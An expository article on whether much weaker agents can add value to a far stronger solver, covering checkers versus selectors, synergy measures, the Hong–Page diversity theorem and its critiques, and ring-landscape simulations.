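# Can much weaker agents add anything to a far stronger problem solver?

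## What it means for a weaker agent to add something

Research on group problem solving in psychology, economics, statistics and computer science compares what agents achieve together with what each achieves alone. The agents may be people, computer programs or a mixture, and most of the research deals with agents of roughly similar ability. A narrower question is whether a group of one very able agent and several much less able ones can do better than the able one alone. This question arises when a chess grandmaster consults club players, or when someone works with an AI system that does their job better than they do.

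Published results seem to conflict. Hong and Page (2004) proved that a diverse group can outperform a group of the most able individuals. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that, across 106 experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Defining some terms first makes it easier to compare these claims.

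The *strong solver* is the agent with the best average result on a task when working alone. A *weak solver* is any agent well below that level, and the *gap* is the difference between their solo results. All three depend on the task. A physician may be the strong solver for a diagnosis and a weak solver for the billing dispute that follows.

### Search and judgement

Tasks differ in whether a proposed answer can be reliably checked. In *search*, there is a *checker*, a procedure that reliably determines whether a proposed answer is right or better than another. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a study of repeated attempts by language models, gives the standard cases: a program that has to pass a set of tests, a proof that goes through a proof assistant (software that verifies each logical step), and a number that can be compared with an answer key. In *judgement*, there is no such procedure,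 at least not in time to help. For example, a panel reading an ambiguous scan must turn several opinions into one. It does this with a *selector*, such as a vote, a chairperson or a rule like "trust the more confident", which may or may not be reliable.

The distinction between search and judgement matters because weak solvers produce many bad answers. A bad proposal in search wastes only the time needed to check it, but in judgement it can displace a good one. Experiments with people are consistent with this. In *The Task Space* (Hu et al., 2026), 1,231 participants worked on 20 tasks alone or in groups, and the task feature that best predicted a group's advantage was whether the task had a demonstrably correct answer.

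Many real tasks fall between the two. A finite set of tests and a grading model are both selectors, even if people call them checkers, because the tests let some wrong programs pass and the model can reward an answer that only looks right.

### Five ways to contribute

A weak solver can offer *proposals*, which are candidate answers or possible next moves in a longer search. Their worth depends on *coverage*, meaning the problems that at least one member of the group can solve or the moves that at least one member can find. A proposal that the strong solver would have made anyway adds nothing to coverage.

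A weaker agent can cast *votes*, so that its answer helps decide the group's. It can also supply *checks*, looking over the strong solver's work and objecting to what seems wrong. Checking sometimes takes much less skill than solving, since a reader who could never have produced a long calculation may still notice a lost minus sign. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) give checking some mathematical support in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider fixed rules for combining probability estimates on yes-or-no questions, where each agent's stated probabilities match the true frequencies. Any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the worst member must in effect always follow the same agent, except when another agent is completely certain. That exception covers catching obvious errors, but not objections the checker is only 95% sure of.

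*Direction* covers choosing the problem, dividing it into parts, and deciding when to stop pursuing an approach. Finally, a weak solver can contribute *labour* by taking over routine parts of the work, which frees the strong solver's time. This may help even if the strong solver would also do those parts better, but only where its time is scarce.

Theory covers these five very unevenly. The results in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), for instance, apply only to rules that combine answers and confidence ratings the team members have already given. They don't cover discussion that leads to a new answer, or most of what direction and labour involve.

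### Better than whom, and at what cost

A team shows *synergy* when it does better than its best member alone. It shows *augmentation* when it does better than its weaker member alone, whether or not it beats the best. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people who talk about the promise of human-AI teams mean synergy, because without it one would simply use the better of the two. They accept that augmentation is a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. *Collective intelligence in teams* describes a similar pair of terms from research on human teams, where a team has weak synergy if it beats its average member and strong synergy if it beats its best.

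When the gap in ability is large, augmentation is almost no evidence that the weaker solver contributes. An agent that solves 40 problems in 100 can reach 95 by copying from one that solves 95. The team then does far better than its weaker member would alone, even though that member has added nothing. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) makes the same point about recent chess research, where evidence that players improve with an engine's help does not establish synergy between player and engine.

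As Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) observe in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, synergy is a yes-or-no property that can be established only once the right answers are known. It doesn't measure how large the gain was or what resources it took. A second member brings extra hours or computation, which the strong solver might have used just as well. The *equal-budget comparison* therefore gives the strong solver, working alone, the same total time, money or computation as the mixed team. It is the strictest of the tests because the team must beat the best alternative use of its own resources.

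Results for teams of language models depend heavily on what the team is compared with. In the studies that *PACE* (2026) brings together, the team's relative score fell in 64 of 72 settings when the single model was also allowed several attempts instead of one. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a tie between a team with divided roles and one agent, even when the team received two to three times the computation. But in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), several small teams working in parallel beat both a set of separate agents and one large team on the same budget, though the method needs a checker to pick out the best team's result. That study is about how to organise agents and leaves open what much weaker ones would add.

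### A worked example: 95 and 40

Suppose the strong solver gets 95 of 100 problems right and the weak solver gets 40, including 38 that the strong solver also gets right. Of the other 62 problems, 57 are solved only by the strong solver, 2 only by the weak solver, and 3 by neither.

With a perfect checker, the pair gets 97, because it keeps all of the strong solver's correct answers and adds the two that only the weak solver got right. No method of choosing between their answers can do better. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) states the general rule that a selector cannot exceed the coverage of the answers it is given, and only new candidates can raise that limit.

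Without the checker, a pair that tosses a coin on the 59 problems where exactly one agent is right will get half of them right on average. Adding the 38 problems that both agents solve gives 67.5, the average of their individual scores of 95 and 40. This is 27.5 fewer than the strong solver gets alone.

A better selector would mostly choose the strong solver's answer and occasionally overrule it. If it catches both problems that only the weak solver gets right, the team scores 97 minus the number of times the selector wrongly overrules the strong solver on the 57 problems that only the strong solver gets right. One such mistake leaves the team at 96, still ahead of the strong solver alone. Two bring it down to 95, which only matches the strong solver, and any more leave it behind.

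Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general version for a person working with a more accurate AI on a yes-or-no question. If the team never rejects an answer that both partners gave, it achieves synergy exactly when right overrulings of the AI outnumber wrong ones. In one of the clinical studies they reanalyse, radiologists read knee scans first alone and then with a simulated AI. The radiologists rightly kept to their own reading against the AI 202 times and wrongly did so 238 times. They finished at 77% correct, a point above their unaided result but three points below the AI's. This was augmentation without synergy, even though the AI was only four points more accurate than the unaided radiologists.

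### Gap, error correlation, and the quality of the checker or selector

The evidence on real groups depends on these three quantities, and the example shows the effect of each. To show the effect of the gap, the table holds the strong solver at 95 and varies the weak one. This assumes that the weak solver is as likely to succeed on problems the strong one fails as on any others.

| Weak solver alone | Pair with a perfect checker | Pair choosing at random | Share of disagreements the selector must get right to break even |
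|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 99.5 | 92.5 | 68% |
| 80 | 99 | 87.5 | 83% |
| 60 | 98 | 77.5 | 93% |
| 40 | 97 | 67.5 | 97% |
| 20 | 96 | 57.5 | 99% |

With a perfect checker, even a very weak partner helps a little, and the benefit shrinks slowly as the gap in strength grows. Without one, the selector soon has to be very accurate for the partner to help. The last column shows the error rate at which the benefit disappears. It uses a formula from *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026), which divides the most that perfect selection could gain by the share of problems on which the members differ. In the 95-and-40 case this is 2 divided by 59, or about 3.4%. The paper's own experiment used five versions of one AI model, trained identically except for the random seed and nearly equal in strength. There a selector had to be right on only about 52% of the problems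 where the versions differed, counting a problem as solved if a version succeeded on at least a tenth of its tries. Results from evenly matched teams are therefore a poor guide to very uneven ones.

*Error correlation* is the degree to which two solvers go wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. Direction matters for numerical estimates, where two forecasters may both guess too high. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Guo and colleagues define it as the statistical correlation between the two solvers' errors. In the worked example it is zero, because the weak solver gets 40% of the problems that the strong solver gets right and also 40% of those that the strong solver gets wrong. This assumption is fairly generous, since a novice usually fails on problems that an expert can't solve.

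The correlation is easy to misread when one solver is much stronger than the other. With solo scores of 95 and 40 out of 100, it cannot rise above about 0.19. At that value the weak solver is completely redundant, because it solves none of the five problems that the strong one misses, even though 0.19 looks like near-independence. At the minimum, about −0.28, the weak solver solves all five. Even then, the team would beat the strong solver alone only if a selector settled more than 92% of their disagreements correctly.

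The obvious methods of selecting an answer can fail badly. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, tested ten language models on programming problems and found that small models solved some that the larger ones missed. At best, the number of problems that at least one model solved was 83% above the best single model's total. Choosing the programs most similar to the others fell into what they call a "popularity trap", because models often produce the same wrong program. Choosing a varied shortlist recovered up to 95% of the possible total, but a shortlist still needs tests to show which program works. Cakiroglu and colleagues also had trouble with selection when they added five versions of a smaller model to their original five. A statistical test then detected real differences in which problems the members could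 solve, but none of the selectors they tried turned those differences into a gain.

Even with a good checker, running the strong solver again may add more than running a weak one. Suppose that a second strong run would solve 3 of the 5 problems the first run failed. With a perfect checker, two strong runs then solve 98 problems, against 97 for one strong run and one weak run. If both kinds of run cost the same, the second strong run is the better use of the money. A lower price for the weak solver can reverse this, because at a hundredth of the cost it gets a hundred attempts for the price of one strong run.

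Part of the weak solver's apparent contribution may also be luck. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that an ideal selector seemed able to gain 11.3 percentage points over the best of their five near-identical versions. When they randomly reshuffled each problem's recorded successes among the versions, the same calculation still showed a gain of 9.6 points, so sampling noise could account for most of the apparent specialisation. With another try, the strong solver might likewise have solved the two problems that only the weak solver got right.

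More runs of the strong solver cannot supply an answer that it never produces. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such cases blind spots and separates them from ordinary misses, which the strong solver will eventually get right with more attempts. If the weak solver's two successes are among the three problems that the strong solver's second run solves, the weak solver adds nothing to a team that can make a second run. If they are the two problems that remain, the three runs together solve every problem in the set. Telling these situations apart requires many runs of the strong solver on the same problems, because it may fail once, or even several times, through bad luck.

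## The theorem that diversity can beat ability

The best-known mathematical result on mixed groups concerns solvers with blind spots. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) proved that under certain conditions a random group beats a group of the best individuals. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability", and the political theorist Hélène Landemore later used the theorem to argue for democracy over rule by experts. Several mathematicians have since objected to the proof, the assumptions or the slogan. Most of the dispute is about experts versus ordinary people, but the theorem's assumptions also determine what a weak solver can add to a strong one.

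### What the theorem states

The model starts with a finite set of possible solutions to a problem, such as all possible designs for an engine. A value function *V* gives each solution a number between 0 and 1. Exactly one solution, the optimum, has the value 1.

An agent is a function φ that takes any starting solution *x* and returns φ(*x*), the solution where the agent's search stops. Its solo score is the average value of its stopping points over all possible starts. Every agent must meet two conditions:

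- It never makes things worse: *V*(φ(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*) for every *x*.
- Running it again from its own stopping point changes nothing: φ(φ(*x*)) = φ(*x*).

The population of agents must meet three more:

- *Difficulty*: no agent reaches the optimum from every start.
- *Diversity*: for every solution except the optimum, at least one agent moves away from it.
- *Uniqueness*: a single agent has the highest solo score.

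Agents may cooperate in any way, as long as the group gets stuck only where every member is stuck. The simplest way is a relay, in which each agent starts where the previous one stopped.

The theorem compares two groups of *N*₁ agents. The random group is drawn from the population, and the same agent can be drawn more than once. The "best" group consists of the *N*₁ agents with the highest solo scores from a larger group of *N* agents drawn in the same way. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are values of *N*₁ and *N* for which the random group scores higher.

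### The proof, with a die

The mathematician Abigail Thompson gives a simple version of the argument in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She takes a population of six agents, one for each face of a die, and lets agent 1 be the best.

1. Throw the die 50 times and put the agents that come up into the random group. All six will almost certainly be there, since the chance that any is missing is only about 1 in 1,500.
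2. This group always finds the optimum. At any other solution some member can make a move, each move raises the value, and there are only finitely many solutions to pass through.
3. Throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best 50 agents. Agent 1 will come up about 1,667 times, so all 50 will be copies of agent 1.
4. Fifty copies of agent 1 do exactly what one copy does, because running it again changes nothing. By the difficulty condition, agent 1 fails from at least one start. The random group therefore wins.

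Here *N*₁ is 50 and *N* is 10,000. Hong and Page use the same argument in their proof for any finite population. If the least likely agent has probability *m* of being picked on each draw, *n* random agents are all stuck at a given non-optimal solution with probability at most (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The law of large numbers ensures that a big enough second draw contains *N*₁ copies of the best agent.

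### Four solutions and three agents

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that shows what each agent contributes. It has four solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with values 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and three agents that together satisfy the theorem's conditions. The table shows where each agent and each pair stops from each starting solution. The pairs' scores come from working through the relay.

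| Who searches | From *a* | From *b* | From *c* | From *d* | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | 10/16 |
| Agent 1 | *b* | *b* | *d* | *d* | 12/16 |
| Agent 2 | *a* | *c* | *c* | *d* | 11/16 |
| Agent 3 | *b* | *b* | *c* | *d* | 11/16 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | *d* | *d* | *d* | *d* | 16/16 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | *b* | *b* | *d* | *d* | 12/16 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | *c* | *c* | *c* | *d* | 13/16 |

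Agents 2 and 3 have the same solo score, and each knows only one move. Agent 2 can go from *b* to *c*. Agent 1 gets stuck short of the optimum only at *b*, so the two together always reach it. Agent 3 can go from *a* to *b*, which agent 1 can already do, so agent 3 adds nothing. A manager therefore can't tell from solo scores which of the two to hire as agent 1's partner. Hong and Page likewise conclude that a person's value to a group depends on what the others can already do.

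Romaniega writes that a group without agent 1 cannot outperform it in this example, but the last row shows agents 2 and 3 together averaging 13/16 against agent 1's 12/16. The remark is wrong by average value, which is how the paper scores individual agents. It is right if success means reaching the optimum, *d*, a standard the paper also uses. Only agent 1 can go from *c* to *d*, so the other two never reach *d* unless they start there.

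The gap between the agents is small in this example, but the theorem sets no limit on it. Suppose there are 100 solutions, numbered 1 to 100, and the value of each is its number divided by 100. A strong agent jumps to 100 from everywhere except 50, where it gets stuck. A weak agent can make only one move, from 50 to 51. This setup meets all the theorem's conditions. The strong agent scores 0.995 and the weak one 0.5051, barely above the 0.505 for doing nothing. Together they score 1, because the weak agent moves the search from 50 to 51 and the strong one then jumps to 100.

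In the University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*, Page imagines a consultant trying to improve on an ice cream by Ben and Jerry. They know far more about ice cream than she does, but she might still find a better flavour because she tries different variations.

### The missing condition

As Hong and Page stated it, the theorem is false. The diversity condition requires that for every solution short of the optimum, some agent moves away from it, but the move doesn't have to be an improvement. In Thompson's counterexample, the solutions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have values 1, 2, 2 and 3. The best agent goes from *a* to *d* but is stuck at *b* and *c*. A second agent moves from *b* to *c*, and a third moves from *c* back to *b*. This satisfies the diversity condition, but no agent gets from *b* or *c* to *d*, so the three together do no better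 than the best one alone.

Thompson easily repairs this by requiring *V* to be one-to-one, meaning that no two solutions have the same value. Since agents never lower the value, every move is then an improvement. Alternatively, one can require directly that for each solution except the optimum, at least one agent improves it.

Page defended the theorem in a 2015 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, from which Romaniega quotes. He called the counterexample erroneous, saying it breaks a condition in his 2007 book that some agents can always find a solution "of higher value". Romaniega replies that the book has no such wording. It requires only that some of the agents do not have a "local optimum" at any given solution short of the optimum.

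Page is probably right about what he and Hong intended. Their 2004 paper at one point defines a local optimum as a solution from which the agent sees nothing of higher value. By that definition, *b* and *c* are local optima for all three of Thompson's agents, so the counterexample violates the condition. But the paper's formal assumption is weaker, and Thompson's agents satisfy it.

In another defence, published in *Critical Review* in 2017, the economist Daniel Kuehn argued that people choosing between two equally good options don't get stuck in practice, so a simple tie-breaking rule is enough to save the theorem. Romaniega answers that such a rule can choose between *b* and *c* but can't get anyone to *d*. This is correct for Thompson's three agents. Kuehn's rule works only if it also restricts which agents are allowed, which amounts to Thompson's repair. For example, if everyone has to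 treat *c* as better than *b*, the agent that moves from *c* back to *b* is no longer allowed, and the diversity condition then requires an agent that can go from *c* to *d*.

Romaniega also found an error in the uniqueness condition. Hong and Page state that there is always one best agent if *V* is one-to-one and all starts are equally likely. But suppose the four solutions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have values 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One agent moves only from *c* to *d*, and another moves from *a* and *b* to *c*. Both score 0.625 on average, and together they always reach the optimum, so no random group can beat them. Exact ties are rare, and Hong and Page also make the weaker claim that uniqueness "generically" holds. But in practice, tests measure ability with some error, and Romaniega points out that several people may then be equally good candidates for the top place.

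### Copies of the best agent

The random group's win depends on the other group being copies of one agent. Thompson calls this "strikingly restrictive and artificial", since it rules out any sensible division of work. Ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would all paint the same wall, whereas ten people would divide the walls among themselves. Romaniega adds that, under the theorem's assumptions, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would get no further on a hard problem than one.

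Hong and Page anticipated part of this objection. They called the identical agents an "artifact of the finite version" of the theorem and said that, in a more general version, the best agents are merely similar. Romaniega replies that the general version also has copies, and that the similarity comes from an added assumption that the top agents cluster around the best one. If no agent may appear twice, the result can fail even in the finite version. In the four-solution example, the three best distinct agents make up the whole population, and they always find the optimum.

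Diversity can still help in a model without copies. In the model in *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023), each agent has some probability of making progress with each skill, and only some skills are useful on a given problem. Suppose two agents each have two skills, and each skill gives them a 50% chance of success when it is useful. If only one of 20 skills helps with the problem, the pair succeeds 10% of the time when they have no skills in common and 7.5% when they have the same skills. More ability also raises the chance of success, so a team that is both able and diverse does better still.

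The same model can describe a large gap in ability. Suppose a weak agent has one skill, which succeeds 10% of the time. If the strong agent lacks that skill, adding the weak agent raises the chance of solving a problem where only that skill helps from 0 to 10%. If the strong agent already succeeds with that skill 90% of the time, the chance rises only from 90% to 91%.

### The charge of triviality

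Page wrote in his book that the theorem is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". Thompson's main complaint is that the theorem has hardly more content than that equation. The assumptions already guarantee that all the agents together find the optimum and that the best one alone sometimes doesn't. Romaniega shortens the argument further. The difficulty condition guarantees a starting point from which the best agent stops short of the optimum. The repaired diversity condition guarantees that another agent can improve on that stopping point. The two together must then beat the best agent alone, because neither ever makes a solution worse. This argument doesn't need random draws or copies of agents.

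Both critics also object to how Hong and Page apply the theorem. In the 2004 paper's example, an organisation has 1,000 applicants, who score between 60% and 90% on a test, and must decide whether to hire 20 of the top scorers or 20 at random. The theorem doesn't settle this choice, because its group sizes are not fixed in advance and may have to exceed the number of different agents in the population. In an example with 12 agents, Romaniega calculates that it takes about 17 draws on average to include the best agent and one suitable partner, and about 36 to include everyone. A large enough random group will also almost certainly contain the best agent.

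These objections are convincing against the slogan. The theorem does not show that a group of mediocre people can replace an expert, since the winning group normally includes the expert. But Romaniega's short argument does apply to a strong solver with weaker partners. The argument is mathematically trivial, but it shows that we would have to find out whether any weak solver in a real team can improve on an answer where the strong one is stuck. One such case is enough for synergy. The full diversity condition requires that some weak solver can do this wherever the strong solver gets stuck, which is much harder to believe when the gap in ability is large.

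### Choices between two options

Weymark showed in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) that the theorem cannot apply to yes-or-no questions. The diversity condition requires some agent to leave the wrong option, and with only two options, that agent must move to the right one. It also stays at the right option if it starts there, because agents never move to a worse option. It is therefore always right, which the difficulty condition forbids.

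This excludes many of the cases where people hope a weaker partner will help, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a defendant is guilty. Other models deal with such choices. *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* (Duijf, 2026) covers choices between two options. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) covers voting among any number of options and measures a group's diversity by how rarely its members follow an opinion leader. Karge's results are about votes, whereas agents in Hong and Page's model improve a shared solution one after another.

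### When a weak agent can do harm

When the gap in ability is large, the most important condition is that no agent ever makes a solution worse. Together with the shared value function, this means that even the weakest agent recognises a better solution without error. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, criticises the theorem for relying on such an "oracle assumption", which he thinks understates the complexity of political problems. Romaniega adds that people in politics often disagree about what counts as better, so they may have no common value function.

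The agents that Hong and Page call "intelligent" need almost no skill. An agent that never moves from any starting point meets both of the conditions on individual agents. But the agents must be perfectly reliable and never make a solution worse. Real novices are rarely this reliable, because someone who can't solve a problem often can't tell a good change from a bad one either.

Romaniega proves a counter-theorem, "ability trumps diversity", by relaxing this condition very slightly. Agents now speak in random order, and discussion stops if one agent reverses the move another has just made. No member of the able group lowers the value. From some starting points all its members know the answer, and from each other starting point exactly one member can make progress. The diverse group can reach every better solution from almost every starting point, but one member makes a harmful move at one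 solution. The able group finds the optimum with probability 1, while the diverse group's discussion sometimes stops in a disagreement over the harmful move, so that group's average score is below 1.

The counter-theorem also has weaknesses, and Romaniega does not claim that it describes real groups. Its able group is perfect by assumption, just as Hong and Page's random group is. It also shows only that the diverse group does worse, possibly by a tiny amount.

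In the example with 100 solutions, the weak agent's one useful move raises the pair's score from 0.995 to 1. But suppose it also has the last word, and sometimes replaces the final answer with a random solution that it believes is better. Each such mistake lowers the score by 0.495 on average, so the pair does worse than the strong agent alone if the weak agent makes this mistake more than about 1% of the time. Geller and Misiurewicz's model leaves out this danger too, because adding an agent there can never lower the team's chance of success.

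With a checker, bad proposals waste only the time spent checking them, so the theorem's condition holds for the weak agent and the checker together, even if the agent guesses at random. The strong solver can be the checker if it can recognise a good idea that it would never have had. The weak agent still has to propose something useful where the strong one is stuck. Hong and Page's model also leaves out the time that checking takes, and its agents can pass a solution around as many times as they like.

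## Simulations of group search on different kinds of problem

The simulation in Hong and Page's paper gives figures for how large a group has to be and how much it gains, which the theorem in the same paper does not. Later researchers have rerun the simulation on other kinds of problem. It is also useful for studying weak solvers, because the model lists every move each agent can make.

### A ring of 2,000 values

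The problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each point represents a possible solution, and higher values are better. An agent is an ordered list of three different jump lengths between 1 and 12, which makes 1,320 possible agents. The agent tries its jumps in order, over and over. It moves whenever a jump would take it to a point with a higher value, and stops when none of the three would.

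In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) describe an agent with the jumps 3, 8 and 2 that starts at point 1987. Point 1990 has a lower value, so the agent stays where it is. Point 1995 has a higher value, so it moves there. It then checks points 1997, 1998 and, because the ring wraps round, 3. All three have lower values, so it stops at 1995, which has a value of 82.

As in the theorem, scores are averages over all possible starting points, and a group searches in relay until every member is stuck. Hong and Page compared a group of the agents with the highest solo scores against a group picked at random. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 rings, and the random group won on 97.6% of them (*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, 2019).

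| Simulation | Group size | Longest jump | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Page | 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Hong and Page | 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Hong and Page | 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |
| Grim and colleagues | 9 | 12 | 92.53 | 94.82 |

The random groups win reliably, but by only one to three points, and their members are only slightly weaker than the best agents. In one run Hong and Page describe, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The original simulation therefore provides no direct evidence about large gaps in ability.

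The simulation also doesn't illustrate the theorem because, as Thompson points out, the ring usually breaks the theorem's diversity condition. If the highest point is more than one jump from the second-highest, every agent that lands on the second-highest gets stuck there.

### Randomness or coverage

Thompson reproduced the result but thinks the random group wins because of its randomness rather than its diversity. Computer scientists have long known that adding randomness can improve an algorithm. To test her explanation, she built groups of ten agents, with jumps of up to 20, that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups all did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

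The measure is flawed because it compares two agents' lists position by position. It treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same jumps. Ten agents can reach the maximum diversity with only ten different jumps among them, for example (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on round to (10, 1, 2). Ten random agents have about 16 of the 20 possible jumps among them on average, so they can easily cover more jumps than a group that is "maximally diverse" by this measure.

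The online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* describes a better test. Grim and colleagues chose only the first member of each group at random, then gave each new member, as far as possible, jumps that the others lacked. These groups beat the random ones on every type of ring they tried. They also cite a 2019 paper by Singer, one of the team, which concludes that diverse groups are clearly stronger than random ones on some measures of diversity. This is good evidence that the result comes from coverage rather than randomness.

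Grim and colleagues list the best agents for each of ten sample rings, and these agents share many of their jumps. On the first ring, all nine have the jumps 4 and 12, and the group has only five different jumps. Across the ten rings, the best groups have between four and seven of the twelve possible jumps, whereas nine random agents have about eleven on average.

In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found that nearly half of the random groups of ten had all twelve jumps. They put the share of groups missing "more than two" at 13%, but a direct calculation gives 13% for two or more and only about 1% for more than two. So the random groups win largely because they can try almost every move the model allows. Four agents with no jumps in common would have all twelve, so a fifth could not add a new one.

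### Nine agents or several starts

The relay group has to begin at one given point and stay together. A single agent that could start again elsewhere would do much better than its solo score suggests. None of these papers makes this comparison, but the rules of the model allow a good estimate if we assume that every point an agent looks at is new to it. Writing *v* for a value as a fraction of 100, the chance that a three-jump agent's search ends at or below *v* is

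1 − (1 − *v*) e^(*v* + *v*²/2 + *v*³/3).

This gives an average of about 85, close to the simulated solo scores. The agent checks about six points per search, including the start. If it searches from four random starts and keeps the best result, it checks about 25 points and averages about 96.

The relay of nine averages just under 95, and it needs 27 looks to establish that all nine members are stuck. It could save many of these looks by remembering which points it had already tried, and this would remove most of the single agent's lead. Even so, on the type of problem that made the case for diversity famous, one ordinary agent can roughly match a diverse group on an equal budget if it can restart from any point. Restarting is easier in a computer search than in physical work such as building a bridge.

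### Problems on which skill carries over

On a purely random ring, a high solo score is mostly luck. Holman and colleagues found that an agent's score on one half of the ring explained only 1% of the variation in scores on the other half. Grim and colleagues found that, across 100 random rings, each of the twelve jumps appeared in 20% to 30% of the best agents, so no jump was good in general. They argue that the "best" agents in the original simulation are not experts, because an expert should also do well on new questions of the same kind.

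To model expertise, they made the ring smoother. They assigned random values only to points a few steps apart, and joined those values with straight lines. The average distance between these points is the *smoothing factor*. On a smoother ring, one small improvement often leads to another, so an agent can climb to higher values.

Skill now carries over from one half of the ring to the other. With a smoothing factor of 1, an agent's score on one half explains about 60% of the variation in scores on the other, and with a factor of 2 or more it explains at least 85%. The best agents also become recognisable by their jumps. At a smoothing factor of 6, almost all of them have a jump of 1, which climbs any slope to the top, and a jump of 12, which gives the best chance of crossing a valley.

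Random groups do better than the best agents up to a smoothing factor of about 4. Above that the best agents win, but only by a small margin. At a smoothing factor of 6, they score 0.760 against 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random groups still win between factors of about 1 and 4, even though skill already carries over in that range.

A group with fewer jumps can win even when no agent ever accepts a lower point, because an improvement can lead the search away from a bigger one. Suppose a strong agent can jump three steps and a weak agent one step, and the points from the start onwards have the values 10, 20, 5, 90, 15, 25 and 30. Alone, the strong agent jumps from 10 to 90 and stops. If the weak agent goes first, it moves from 10 to 20 and gets stuck. The strong agent then finds only 15 three steps further on, so the pair finishes at 20.

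Mayo-Wilson remarks in *Comments on “Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes”* that adding a member can never make a group worse in these models. This is true if the newcomer begins only after the others are stuck. The example shows that a weak solver can otherwise do harm, even if it makes only real improvements, by making them too early.

### Larger pools, tournaments and mixed groups

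The outcome depends on how far agents can jump as well as on smoothness. When Grim and colleagues allowed longer jumps, the random groups recovered. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best agents win when the longest jump is 12, but random groups win again when it is 24. As a very rough "rule of three", random groups do better when the longest jump is at least three times the smoothing factor. Grim and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since the jumps that experts favour are a smaller share of a larger pool.

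How the group works together also matters. In a *tournament*, all members search from the same point and the group moves to the best result any of them finds. In the example above, the pair would go straight to 90. Grim and colleagues found that this choice affects the results on smoother rings, and that tournaments strongly favour random groups when jumps can be longer than about 10. Hong and Page had thought that their results did not depend on how the group worked together.

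Their supplement also reports on groups of nine that mix the best agents with random ones. In tournaments with jumps of up to 12, every mixture beat both the all-best and the all-random group, and groups with three or four of the best agents did best. In relays at smoothing factors above 8, the ideal group had seven or eight of the best agents and one or two random ones. These are the most encouraging results for a strong team considering a weaker member. But they show only that a ninth expert adds less than a random agent when the other eight experts already know much the same moves, not what eight weak agents would add to one expert.

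The supplement does include the single best agent, which usually does far worse than any group of nine. The exception is relays with jumps of up to 24 and smoothing factors between 20 and 30, where the best agent alone beats nine random ones.

In *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving* (2021), Reijula and Kuorikoski argue that the original task is too impoverished for ability to mean much. They therefore gave the random ring a staircase, which is a series of rising values that an agent can climb only with certain jumps, such as 5 and 12. When the staircase required three different jumps, groups of the best agents beat groups of random agents at sizes up to about ten. In larger groups the random agents caught up, because together they again held nearly every jump. When the staircase required more jumps, large random groups did slightly better than large groups of the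 best agents.

They also tested an older model by Hong and Page in which a solution is a row of yes-or-no choices and an agent can reverse certain combinations of them. With 20 choices, there are more than a million possible solutions. When the starting point and the order of moves varied, random groups and the best agents did about equally well. One likely reason is that a small group cannot hold all the possible moves in this model, though it can on a ring with only twelve jumps.

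Reijula and Kuorikoski used this model to measure how often a new member contributes more than the previous one did. With one move per agent, this happened 23% of the time for the third member and 12% for the eighth. Late arrivals can therefore add more than the member before them, but they usually add less.

### A strong solver that knows nearly every move

All the agents in the ring simulations have three jumps, so none is vastly more capable than the others. Holman and colleagues suggest giving some agents more jumps, in line with Page's remark that people with high IQ scores probably have more tools, but they did not simulate this. We can work out the most important result of that change from the rules alone.

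Suppose a strong solver has all twelve jumps and its partners have three each. The strong solver stops only at a point at least as high as every point it can reach in one jump. No partner can move from there, because its three jumps are among the twelve that the strong solver has already tried. So on random rings, smooth rings and staircases, weak agents add nothing once the strong solver has finished, however many there are.

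Thompson's ideal algorithm is the extreme case. It checks every point on the ring, so it always finds the highest one, and no team can do better.

Now suppose the strong solver lacks only the jump 7. Judging by the scores of large random groups, it would average about 94 alone. It can choose between two partners:

- The first partner has three of the strong solver's own jumps and scores about 85 alone. It adds nothing.
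- The second partner has only the jump 7 and scores about 72 alone. It can sometimes move when the strong solver is stuck.

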